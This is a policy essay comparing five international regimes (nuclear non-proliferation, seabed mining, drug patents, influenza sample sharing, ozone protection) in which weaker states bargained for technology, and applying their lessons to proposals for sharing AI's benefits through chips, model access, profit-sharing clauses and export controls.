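Since 1945, weaker states have bargained over access to a technology in at least five international regimes, covering nuclear energy, seabed minerals, medicines, virus samples and the chemicals that destroy ozone. In each, a few rich states or their companies had the technology, and the other states had something they could withhold, even if it was only their agreement to a rule. The weaker states' gains ranged from roughly $5 billion in grants to no revenue after half a century.

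### Giving up the bomb

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mines. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the controls were working. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a state that cheated. The Soviet Union had no bombs to give up, but it was secretly trying to build one and could refuse to admit inspectors. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, work out controls afterwards and keep the veto.

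Each sequence required one side to trust the other's promise. Baruch's plan would have had Soviet leaders show foreigners their mines and factories while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have had to destroy those bombs under Gromyko's plan without being able to check what the Soviet Union was building. A better sequence might not have solved this commitment problem, since Stalin probably wanted a bomb on any terms. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

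By 1964 Britain, France and China had the bomb too, and President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s. The nuclear powers now needed other states to forgo it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members agree never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, the nuclear powers offered two promises. Article IV recognises all members' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how. In Article VI, every member undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

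A state without nuclear weapons must forgo them from the day it joins the treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it does. But the nuclear-armed states' pledge to disarm has no deadline, and no inspectors check whether they are keeping it.

India refused to sign for this reason, among others, and one of its later foreign ministers, Jaswant Singh, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightening their sales, which also made technology harder to get for states that had kept their promise. In 2008, after American lobbying, the group exempted India from its main restriction. India can now buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons, but it first spent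 more than thirty years largely cut off from nuclear trade, and few other states have a market large enough to win such an exemption.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term gave the members without weapons one strong source of leverage. In 1995 a majority could have renewed it for another fixed period and made the next renewal depend on disarmament. Instead they extended it indefinitely in return for more promises, including a treaty banning nuclear tests and efforts towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. The Middle East zone does not exist. The 1995 decision was less naive than it now looks, because these states' threat to let the treaty lapse was never very credible. A lapse would also have freed their own neighbours to build bombs.

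The restraint has mostly held. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The world's stock of warheads has also fallen, from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, though mostly because of deals that Washington and Moscow made for their own reasons. The last of those deals, New START, expired in February 2026. The IAEA's technical cooperation fund, which has a target of about €90 million a year in voluntary contributions, pays for peaceful uses such as radiotherapy and crop breeding in poorer countries, but states mostly buy reactors commercially.

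Members review the treaty about every five years. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks in New York in spring 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, for the third conference in a row. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA inspection. Many states also worried about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement.

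Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, since one such issue also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022. Avoiding these issues might help a conference agree on a document, but the conference president reported difficulties with more than one section of the text. A state weighing the treaty's bargain today can also see that India, a non-member, kept its bombs and got reactors, while Iran, a member, was bombed. Iran's breaches make it a poor example of a loyal member, but other governments may still conclude that states do better outside the treaty.

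### The seabed that belonged to everyone

Potato-sized rocks containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie four to five kilometres down on parts of the ocean floor outside any country's waters. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, warned that the few countries able to reach them would take them all. Three years later the General Assembly declared the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind".

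Companies from a few industrial countries had the machinery to mine the seabed. But developing countries had most of the votes at the conference that wrote the new law of the sea, and they could refuse to recognize anyone's right to mine. That recognition matters to mining companies because banks are reluctant to lend billions of dollars for a site that other states might consider stolen.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) created the International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds. Under the Convention, one side divided each site and the other chose. A company that wanted a site had to survey an area large enough for two mines and split it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one half to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The applicant had no reason to make one half worse, because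 it might end up with that half.

A reserved site is useless to a country that cannot mine it, so the convention added a duty to transfer technology. Article 5 of Annex III required contractors to make their mining technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it on the open market. Developing countries with their own contracts could claim the same treatment.

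The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, while 130 states voted for it. President Reagan objected especially to the duty to transfer seabed mining technology. The United States, Britain and West Germany did not sign. By late 1993 sixty states had ratified, enough for the convention to take effect a year later. Nearly all were developing countries, so the seabed mining regime was about to begin with no miners and very little money.

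So they renegotiated, and an agreement of July 1994 provides that Article 5 "shall not apply". The Enterprise has to buy technology on the market or get it through joint ventures, and the Authority may ask contractors to help. The agreement also dropped limits on production and guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the Authority's council. Most industrial countries then joined. The weaker side had given up its main gain partly to bring in the United States, which signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified it or the convention.

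Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so there are no proceeds to share. The Authority has issued about thirty exploration contracts. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsored a claim to some of the reserved sites through a local company that now belongs to the Canada-based firm The Metals Company. Nauru would earn fees if mining began, but it lacks the capability that the 1982 text was meant to provide.

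In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under a 1980 American law, including in international waters. The Metals Company applied within days, for an area that overlapped with one of Nauru's. In 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration certified the company's exploration application, the first it had certified since Trump took office. Two conservation groups sued in September because the agency had not published the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision on its exploration licence and its permit to mine by mid-December. A second firm, Deep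 Sea Minerals Corp., passed an earlier stage of the same process in June, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

A company that mines with only an American permit would pay nothing to the Authority. But it might not be able to sell the metal, because buyers and lenders in countries that belong to the convention may avoid dealing with it. The first American permit will test how much international recognition matters.

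### Patents and pills

Before 1995, about fifty countries granted no patents on medicines. India patented only the method of making a drug, so an Indian firm could legally sell a copy if it found another method. Drug companies in rich countries wanted this to end, while poorer countries wanted to sell more clothing and food in rich markets. The agreements that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995 covered both issues, and a country had to accept all the agreements to join.

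The TRIPS agreement requires members of the World Trade Organization to grant patents of at least twenty years in every field of technology, though countries like India that had no patents on medicines could delay these until 2005. In exchange, rich countries agreed to remove their textile quotas over ten years. The schedule let them keep quotas on 49 percent of the trade until the last day, and they mostly did. Farm subsidies largely survived.

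In 2000, a year of AIDS drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient, and most of the people dying of the disease lived in Africa. In February 2001, the Indian firm Cipla offered the same drugs for $350 a year. Thirty-nine drug companies had sued the South African government over a law that would allow imports of cheaper medicines, but they dropped the case that April after worldwide protests. That autumn, after anthrax spores were mailed to American politicians and journalists, the US government threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic it needed, and Bayer cut its price. This made it hard for American negotiators to argue that African countries should put patents ahead of a health emergency.

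WTO members adopted the Doha Declaration in November 2001. It confirmed that each member can decide the grounds for issuing compulsory licences, which made an existing right safer to use. Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues counted 100 cases between 2001 and 2016 in which governments issued, planned or threatened compulsory or government-use licences for medicines. In some cases, the government got a discount without issuing a licence, which suggests that the threat worked.

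The Declaration left unresolved how countries without drug factories could use compulsory licences. TRIPS allowed these licences mainly for the home market, so such countries had no manufacturer to license. A 2003 decision let other countries manufacture drugs for export to them, but it set so many conditions that only one case has been completed. In that case, the Canadian firm Apotex shipped about 15 million AIDS tablets to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009.

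More than 30 million people now take HIV drugs, at prices below $50 a year in the poorest countries. This is the largest benefit weaker states obtained in any of the five regimes, but the Declaration explains only part of it. Indian factories could copy the early drugs because India's delay had not yet ended, and American and international aid paid for much of the treatment.

The COVID-19 pandemic tested the same rules under time pressure. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents and other protections on everything needed to fight the virus. Members took until June 2022 to agree on a much narrower five-year decision, which covers only vaccines and mostly relaxes the limit on exports under compulsory licences. By then the world had more vaccine than it could use. No country is known to have made vaccines under the decision, which expires in June 2027. Even an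 earlier and broader waiver would not have given manufacturers the knowledge they needed to make the vaccines. When Moderna would not share its methods, a laboratory in Cape Town had to develop its own version from published information.

Poorer countries relied instead on COVAX, a scheme to buy and distribute vaccines jointly. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered about half. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, home of the scheme's main supplier, stopped exports that spring when its own people began dying in large numbers. By the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The total eventually reached 2 billion doses for 146 countries, according to Gavi (2024), the vaccine alliance that ran much of the scheme. That total doesn't show the delay, which mattered because a dose in 2023 protected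 people much less than one in early 2021 would have.

### Samples for vaccines

Influenza changes constantly, so vaccine makers need fresh samples of the virus. For half a century, countries sent theirs free of charge to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), and the laboratories passed suitable strains to manufacturers. The countries that supplied the samples were not entitled to anything in return.

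Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sharing samples of the virus at the end of 2006, after an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* adds that the WHO admitted that others had sought patents on modified samples without the supplying countries' consent. In *One world, one health*, the virologist Malik Peiris recalls that Indonesia could not afford the Australian company's vaccine.

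Foreign scientists had good reason to call Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples dangerous. A new strain could have spread while nobody abroad was studying it, and the country would have been among the first places to suffer. It resumed some sharing in September 2007, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but many developing countries supported its complaint. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* describes how the refusal forced WHO members into negotiations, which had produced no agreement by 2010. By then, H1N1 "swine flu" had spread around the world. Rich countries had ordered most of the vaccine in advance, and the WHO distributed 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but many doses arrived after the worst had passed.

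The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework followed in 2011. It requires companies to contribute in two ways in return for the samples. Manufacturers that use the WHO's laboratory network together pay $28 million a year, about half of what the network costs to run, and most of the money goes to laboratories and planning in poorer countries. A vaccine maker that receives samples also signs a contract with the WHO that commits it to at least two measures from a list, such as donating at least a tenth of its vaccine output in a pandemic or reserving a tenth at an affordable price.

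*15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the yearly payments have brought in $350 million and supported 86 countries. More than 100 contracts also secure about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production. None of that vaccine has been delivered yet, because the world has not had an influenza pandemic since 2009. In the next one, a government might ban vaccine exports, as India did in 2021 during Covid-19, and a contract between a company and the WHO would not stop it.

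The framework did not cover COVID-19, which is not influenza. In May 2025 WHO members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports a committee vote of 124 to none, with 11 abstentions. Article 12 of the text the WHO put before its Assembly sets a target for participating companies to make 20 percent of their output available to the WHO as they produce it during a pandemic. They are to donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

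If companies together made a billion doses a month, the WHO would get 200 million. In ten months, that would match everything COVAX delivered. The division would still be far from equal, because about half the world's people live in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. If they depended on that 20 percent alone, each person in the richer half would have four times as many doses as each person in the poorer half.

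The fixed share was one of developing countries' main demands, according to the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). They had less success in securing the capability to make vaccines themselves. The last dispute was over technology transfer, and the final text calls for transfer "as mutually agreed", which lets a patent owner decline. The seabed convention's transfer duty had been weakened in a similar way in 1994.

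Members put off the hardest part, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit sharing" that would state who owes what in return for samples and genetic data. The agreement cannot open for signature until they finish the annex, and it then needs sixty ratifications. They missed their first deadline, and in May WHO (2026) announced that it would ask for another year. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time* (2026) found 450 bracketed, or disputed, passages in a 17-page draft. The European Union had suggested letting users choose between an open route to pathogen data and a closed one with binding obligations. Developing countries replied that companies would take the open route, which seems likely.

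They have since concentrated on enforceable terms. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reported that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of September's round raised the issue of contracts. That round ended amicably but without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, notes that states had not even settled whether the annex will cover influenza. After the ninth round in November, the Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits. Three more rounds are due by March, and the new deadline is May 2027, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

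The weaker side's leverage may be shrinking while it negotiates. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and is making its own deals with some African countries, which could give it samples outside the system. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that withholding samples never gave countries reliable leverage, because a pathogen that crosses borders has several possible suppliers. Genetic sequencing also reduces the need for samples. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days from a published sequence, without a sample from China.

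Love would impose the obligations when a government authorises or buys a vaccine, because every manufacturer needs that permission. Scientists would also be spared from tracking who used which sequence. But this shifts the leverage to countries with large markets. The European Union could make such a demand, but a small country in an epidemic can't credibly threaten to refuse a vaccine.

### Paying to save the ozone layer

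Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and powered spray cans for decades before chemists found that they destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries, which used more than four-fifths of all CFCs, agreed to halve their use by the end of the century. Developing countries with low use per person had ten extra years to comply.

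China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol. They had done little to damage the ozone layer, and hundreds of millions of their households did not yet own a refrigerator. If those households bought refrigerators that used CFCs, much of the rich countries' effort would be wasted, so rich countries needed the two governments' cooperation. Rich countries also had leverage, because their companies were developing substitutes and the protocol banned trade in the chemicals with non-members.

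The parties met again in London in 1990 and created the Multilateral Fund, to which industrial countries must contribute. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of switching, so a refrigerator factory could claim the extra cost of converting its production line but not the cost of a new building. The first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined, which both had done by 1992.

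The London amendments also made the obligations conditional, acknowledging that developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" receiving the money and technology. A government that cannot comply for lack of either may notify the other parties, and no one can start proceedings against it until the parties have met and considered the matter. This protects weaker states against a broken promise much better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, under which a state that acquired nuclear weapons because others had not disarmed would be in breach.

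Fourteen countries run the Fund, seven developing and seven industrial. They try to reach consensus, and if they can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. The donors as a group therefore can't redirect the money alone or lose control of it. The proposed institute for licensing innovations borrowed from this design.

The Fund has received about $5 billion since 1991, and donors agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and together they have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. In 2022, a UN scientific panel estimated that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state over most of the world by around 2040.

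Neither side behaved perfectly. The amendments promised technology on "fair and most favourable conditions", but an Indian producer that wanted to make a leading substitute was quoted about $25 million, several times what Indian experts thought the technology was worth. Some factories in eastern China kept making a banned CFC after 2010. Monitoring stations detected the emissions, which fell soon after scientists published the finding in 2018.

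The ozone case was also unusually easy. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost Americans $21 billion over the long run and bring them $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer deaths. It put the benefits at $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. On these figures, other countries' cooperation was worth about $2.2 trillion to Americans, far more than the few hundred million dollars for China, India and others. There were also few producers, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

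### What went with kept promises

In the ozone regime, the stronger side needed something from the weaker side, it paid before the weaker side had to meet its obligations, and the two sides had equal control over the money. The table shows how far each of the other regimes shares these three features. It omits the Pandemic Agreement, which is not yet in force.

| Regime | What the stronger side needed | When the weaker side was to benefit | Who decides | What the weaker side received |
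|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Restraint by other states | Technology over time; disarmament with no date | Reviews by consensus, but each nuclear power controls its own arsenal | Modest technical aid; disarmament pledge unmet |
| Seabed minerals | Undisputed rights to mine | Only once mining starts | Since 1994, a council in which groups of states can block decisions | No revenue; transfer duty removed |
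| Medicines | Patent protection abroad | Textile trade mostly ten years later | Consensus of all WTO members | A safer right to license; cheap HIV drugs; late COVID-19 vaccines |
| Influenza samples | Fresh viruses | Cash every year; vaccines only in a pandemic | All WHO members | $350 million; vaccine promise untested |
| Ozone | Restraint by China, India and others | Grants before most cuts fell due | Equal seats, with a majority needed on each side | About $5 billion |

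Strong states seem to make promises when they need something from weaker ones, but that need doesn't seem to ensure that they keep them. The nuclear powers needed restraint from other states at least as much as rich countries needed China's help to protect the ozone layer, yet they did not disarm. They had already obtained that restraint, and the weaker states could not withdraw it without endangering themselves. Indonesia, by contrast, could stop sending virus samples at any time, which made its cooperation more useful in bargaining.

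The results most closely match the timing of what was promised. Both regimes with regular instalments have delivered most of the money. Promises that fell due later, such as disarmament, seabed revenue and early COVID-19 vaccines, mostly failed or were met late. The theory of commitment problems predicts this pattern, but donors may pay early only when the sum is small and they already want to cooperate. Over three decades, the ozone fund has cost rich countries less than one large warship programme, while real disarmament would have required the nuclear powers to give up what they consider their ultimate protection.

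The case for balanced voting is weaker, because only the ozone regime clearly combines it with money to allocate. A sixth case, the Green Climate Fund, counts against it. The fund helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change, and its board has twelve seats each for richer and poorer countries. Yet rich countries didn't reach the $100 billion a year they had promised in climate finance until 2022, two years late. Equal seats protect poorer countries' influence over money that has arrived, but they can't compel parliaments to approve contributions.

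Five regimes are far too few to separate these explanations. Three features, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, so most combinations have one example or none. The ozone regime has all three features, and without it most of the evidence for the pattern would be lost. The regimes also divide very different things. Money can be paid in instalments, a bomb programme is hard to give up gradually, and a vaccine loses much of its value within months. Finally, these are all cases in which weaker states were able to negotiate, and where they had nothing that anyone needed, there was probably no regime to study.

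## How can the benefits of AI be shared?

AI has no counterpart to the ozone fund, and people who want one disagree about what it should distribute. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. The report, written for the British research group GovAI, describes three routes: sharing the resources needed to build AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the profits.

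| What is shared | Who would pay | What the recipient can do alone | What the giver can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the recipient's country | Donor governments, development banks | Train and run models, if it has engineers and electricity | Spare parts, updates and newer chips |
| Credit to rent chips in the cloud | Cloud companies, donors | Keep whatever it has already built | All the computing, at once |
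| Training for engineers | Donors, companies | Use the skills, if the engineers stay | Future courses |
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | The developer, or a government that subsidises it | Very little | Everything |
| A model's published weights | The developer | Run and alter the model on its own computers | Only later versions |
| Money | Companies, taxpayers | Buy whatever others will sell it | Future payments |

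### Chips, models and money

Computing power is the most expensive resource to share. Several governments could jointly fund a regional computing centre, as European states do for the particle accelerators at CERN. A cloud company could instead give developers credit to use its data centres, which is quicker to arrange and easier to cancel.

Each resource is of little use without the others. A country with chips but no engineers can't do much with the chips, and trained engineers often leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding from 2022 that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. A training programme can therefore end up supplying staff to companies in the donor's country.

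Sharing access usually means letting people use a model on the developer's servers at a price they can afford. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Dennis and colleagues doubted that companies would cut prices much for poorer countries, because some companies were already losing money and because customers in richer countries could disguise their location to pay less. They were probably too pessimistic, since OpenAI began selling a more limited plan in India for under $5 a month in August 2025.

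A developer can also publish a model's weights. Chinese companies now publish the strongest of these open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months. The health ministry in the earlier example could run one on its own servers and depend less on its supplier.

Some buyers also want the power to end the arrangement themselves. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of the sale. The switch would help protect Barbados if a model behaved harmfully, but it wouldn't stop the supplier from withdrawing its service.

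Money is the most flexible thing to share, because the recipient can spend it on AI, roads or school meals. But it doesn't guarantee access to the technology, because even a rich government can't buy chips that the United States won't let it have.

### Three motives

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. The first is to raise incomes and improve services in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to build, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical, since a leading state may want allies, customers or cooperation on AI governance.

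Suppose a donor offers the health ministry $100 million a year. If the aim is better health, the money should cover the firm's loss on 100 million consultations. This would help patients immediately but leave the ministry as dependent on the firm as before. If the aim is self-determination, the ministry should use the money to reopen its training college and build a small computing centre. Fewer patients would benefit this year, but the ministry could bargain over the next price rise.

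A donor with geopolitical aims might pay for the consultations only if the ministry bought them from the donor's companies and supported the donor's chip controls. The donor would then be paying partly for the ministry's dependence. Dennis and colleagues warn of conditions like these, including requirements to use one company's cloud and bans on developing a competing model.

Spending on cables, phone masts and reliable electricity serves all three motives, because it would help people use AI, help local firms build it and create customers for foreign companies. Only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and one study of the region found that 47 percent of city residents had internet access, compared with 12 percent of rural residents. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with this infrastructure and with narrow AI applications for health and farming, because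 neither does much to spread dangerous capabilities.

### The dual-use objection

The resources that reduce dependence most are also the hardest to control. A computing centre that trains a model to recognise crop diseases could also train one that helps someone design a pathogen. A developer can't recall published weights if someone later discovers a danger. Sharing may also add competitors at the frontier, who could cut back on safety tests to keep up. If something went wrong, poor countries might suffer most because they have less capacity to respond.

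Developers can reduce the risk of misuse by keeping a model on their own servers and monitoring how people use it. Cloud companies can check what kind of work customers are doing, and future chips might have built-in limits. But each of these safeguards gives suppliers more control, which countries seeking self-determination want to escape.

The strength of the objection depends on what is shared. A pool of 1,000 H100 chips would have less than a thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2, so it could not train a frontier model. It could run or modify an open-weight model, which might be enough for some kinds of misuse, but anyone can already rent chips that can do the same. The objection is much stronger against publishing the weights of a frontier model that can find flaws in hospital software. Leading states also have an interest in applying the objection too widely, because it gives them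 a respectable reason to keep their lead.

### A share of extraordinary profits

Sharing profits avoids most of this danger. The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2019. An AI company would make a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they reached a very high level, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's output. Making the promise costs the company little while such profits are unlikely, and it improves the company's reputation straight away.

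The share rises in brackets, like an income tax. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and the clause uses these illustrative rates:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output ($120 billion);
- 1 percent on profits between that level and 1 percent of world output ($1.2 trillion);
- 20 percent on profits between that level and 10 percent of world output ($12 trillion);
- 50 percent on anything above that.

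A company with $2 trillion in profits would pay nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $160 billion on the remaining $800 billion. The total would be $170.8 billion, or 8.5 percent of its profits. That is about $244 for each of the nearly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty.

The result depends heavily on how concentrated the industry is. If ten companies earned $200 billion each, their combined profits would be the same, but each would owe only $0.8 billion. The clause therefore insures the world against one company becoming enormously rich. It does little if many companies share the same wealth from AI, or if competition passes most of it to customers in rich countries.

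Shareholders may also object when payment is due. OpenAI started with a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, of which the non-profit holds about 26 percent. The cap would have given the non-profit more if OpenAI had become extremely profitable, but the shares already have value.

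The clause also doesn't specify who would receive the money and distribute it. The Windfall Trust, a later project that began at the non-profit Future of Life Institute, aims to build an international institution to do this. The institution could support people everywhere if AI replaced much of their paid work. It could also own shares in AI companies. Dennis and colleagues describe a related idea, a multilateral "AI Growth Bond", under which a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. The table compares the clause with a 2 percent shareholding, assuming that companies pay out all their profits.

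| Profits | Windfall Clause pays | 2 percent shareholding pays |
|---|---|---|
| One company earns $150 billion | $0.3 billion | $3 billion |
| One company earns $2 trillion | $170.8 billion | $40 billion |
| Ten companies earn $200 billion each | $8 billion | $40 billion |

Shares pay more than a promise does, except when one company's profits become huge, and they are harder to take back. But buying 2 percent of a company worth $4 trillion costs $80 billion, unless the company donates the shares.

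### Benefits in return for safety rules

In strategic benefit sharing, a leading state offers AI's benefits to countries that accept its safety rules, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered nuclear energy to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The offer is meant to make joining more attractive than rushing to develop frontier AI.

Whether this works depends on what the leader offers. In a hypothetical example, a latecomer could spend 10 on a risky programme of its own, with a 20 percent chance of catching up and gaining 100. The programme is worth 10 on average after costs, so benefits worth 15 should persuade the latecomer to hold back. If those benefits are money or medical services, the leader can stop providing them when the latecomer breaks the rules. If they include technology that raises the latecomer's chance of catching up to 40 percent, its own programme becomes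 worth 30, and it has good reason to take the technology and leave the agreement. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology intensifies a race in roughly this way.

Critics say such deals buy consent. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, see benefit sharing as another form of soft-power rivalry between the United States and China, which will probably strengthen both countries. They would prefer that countries with some leverage set the terms. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market, so it might demand the means to build frontier systems as well as permission to use them.

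Paying a country to accept a rule isn't wrong in itself. Rich countries paid China and India to give up CFCs, and few people think this wronged either country. Such an offer is much more troubling when the leader created the need it relieves. Suppose a latecomer could buy chips worth 30 to it on the open market. The leader restricts sales, which cuts that value to 10, and then offers to restore it to 20 if the latecomer accepts rules that leave it 5 worse off. The latecomer signs because it gets 15 instead of 10, but that is half of what it could get before the restrictions. Gauthier's proviso would rule out using the restricted value of 10 as the starting point for the bargain. The leader has a better defence if it restricted the chips because of a real danger and the rules reduce that danger for the latecomer too.

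Countries with large markets can set conditions for access to them. In a video message to the Barbados summit, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the call's principles. Barbados could not enforce such a condition alone, but the European Union probably could.

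### Chip rules since January 2025

American export controls limit how much computing power many countries can own. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies would have faced few limits. Most other countries would have had default national caps of roughly 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, and China and other states under American arms embargoes would have remained shut out.

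According to the research firm Kharon, the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May of that year, 48 hours before it was due to start. But the administration did not legally repeal it. A year later, the law firm Pillsbury reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found that the administration's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule. The tier system therefore remained law, although nobody applied it.

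Policy towards China loosened and then tightened. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, began to consider licences for certain advanced chips case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A new rule that took effect on 19 November formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires a licence for chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

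The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that some would end up in China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. Malaysians may still be able to rent the computing power, but a company under American jurisdiction will own it.

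In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the United States is committed to spreading American technology around the world for legitimate commercial purposes. That commitment is consistent with the exemption if the main aim is to have foreign customers, but much less consistent if the aim is to help other countries build for themselves.

### Offers, pledges and payments

The United States now combines these controls with an organised effort to sell AI abroad. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" AI packages for export under the American AI Exports Program, according to Fudan University (2026). These packages can include everything from chips to finished applications. Buyers would get a working system quickly, but they might find it hard to replace one part without replacing the rest.

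China has promised poorer countries AI infrastructure and products since 2023. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Chinese companies' open-weight models are probably a larger contribution so far, because people in other countries can use them without joining an organization. South Korea has proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country is excluded from AI's basic benefits, according to Jahangir and Hendrix.

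The UN has proposed a Global Fund for AI. In July 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres reported on voluntary ways to pay for a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" in every country, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In a February 2026 speech published by the United Nations, he set a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a related training network, but Guterres was still preparing his recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The fund was still only a proposal in late November. Participants at the Barbados summit also suggested regional pools of chips to guarantee each country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework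 to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

| Programme | Amount | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank of the United States, January 2020 to September 2023 | Nearly $8 million | Financing approved for buyers of American AI |
| Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners, 2023 | £80 million | Pledge for AI projects in Africa |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | $100 million | Pledge for training and access |
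| Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 in Kenya, 2024 | $1 billion | Announced digital investment |
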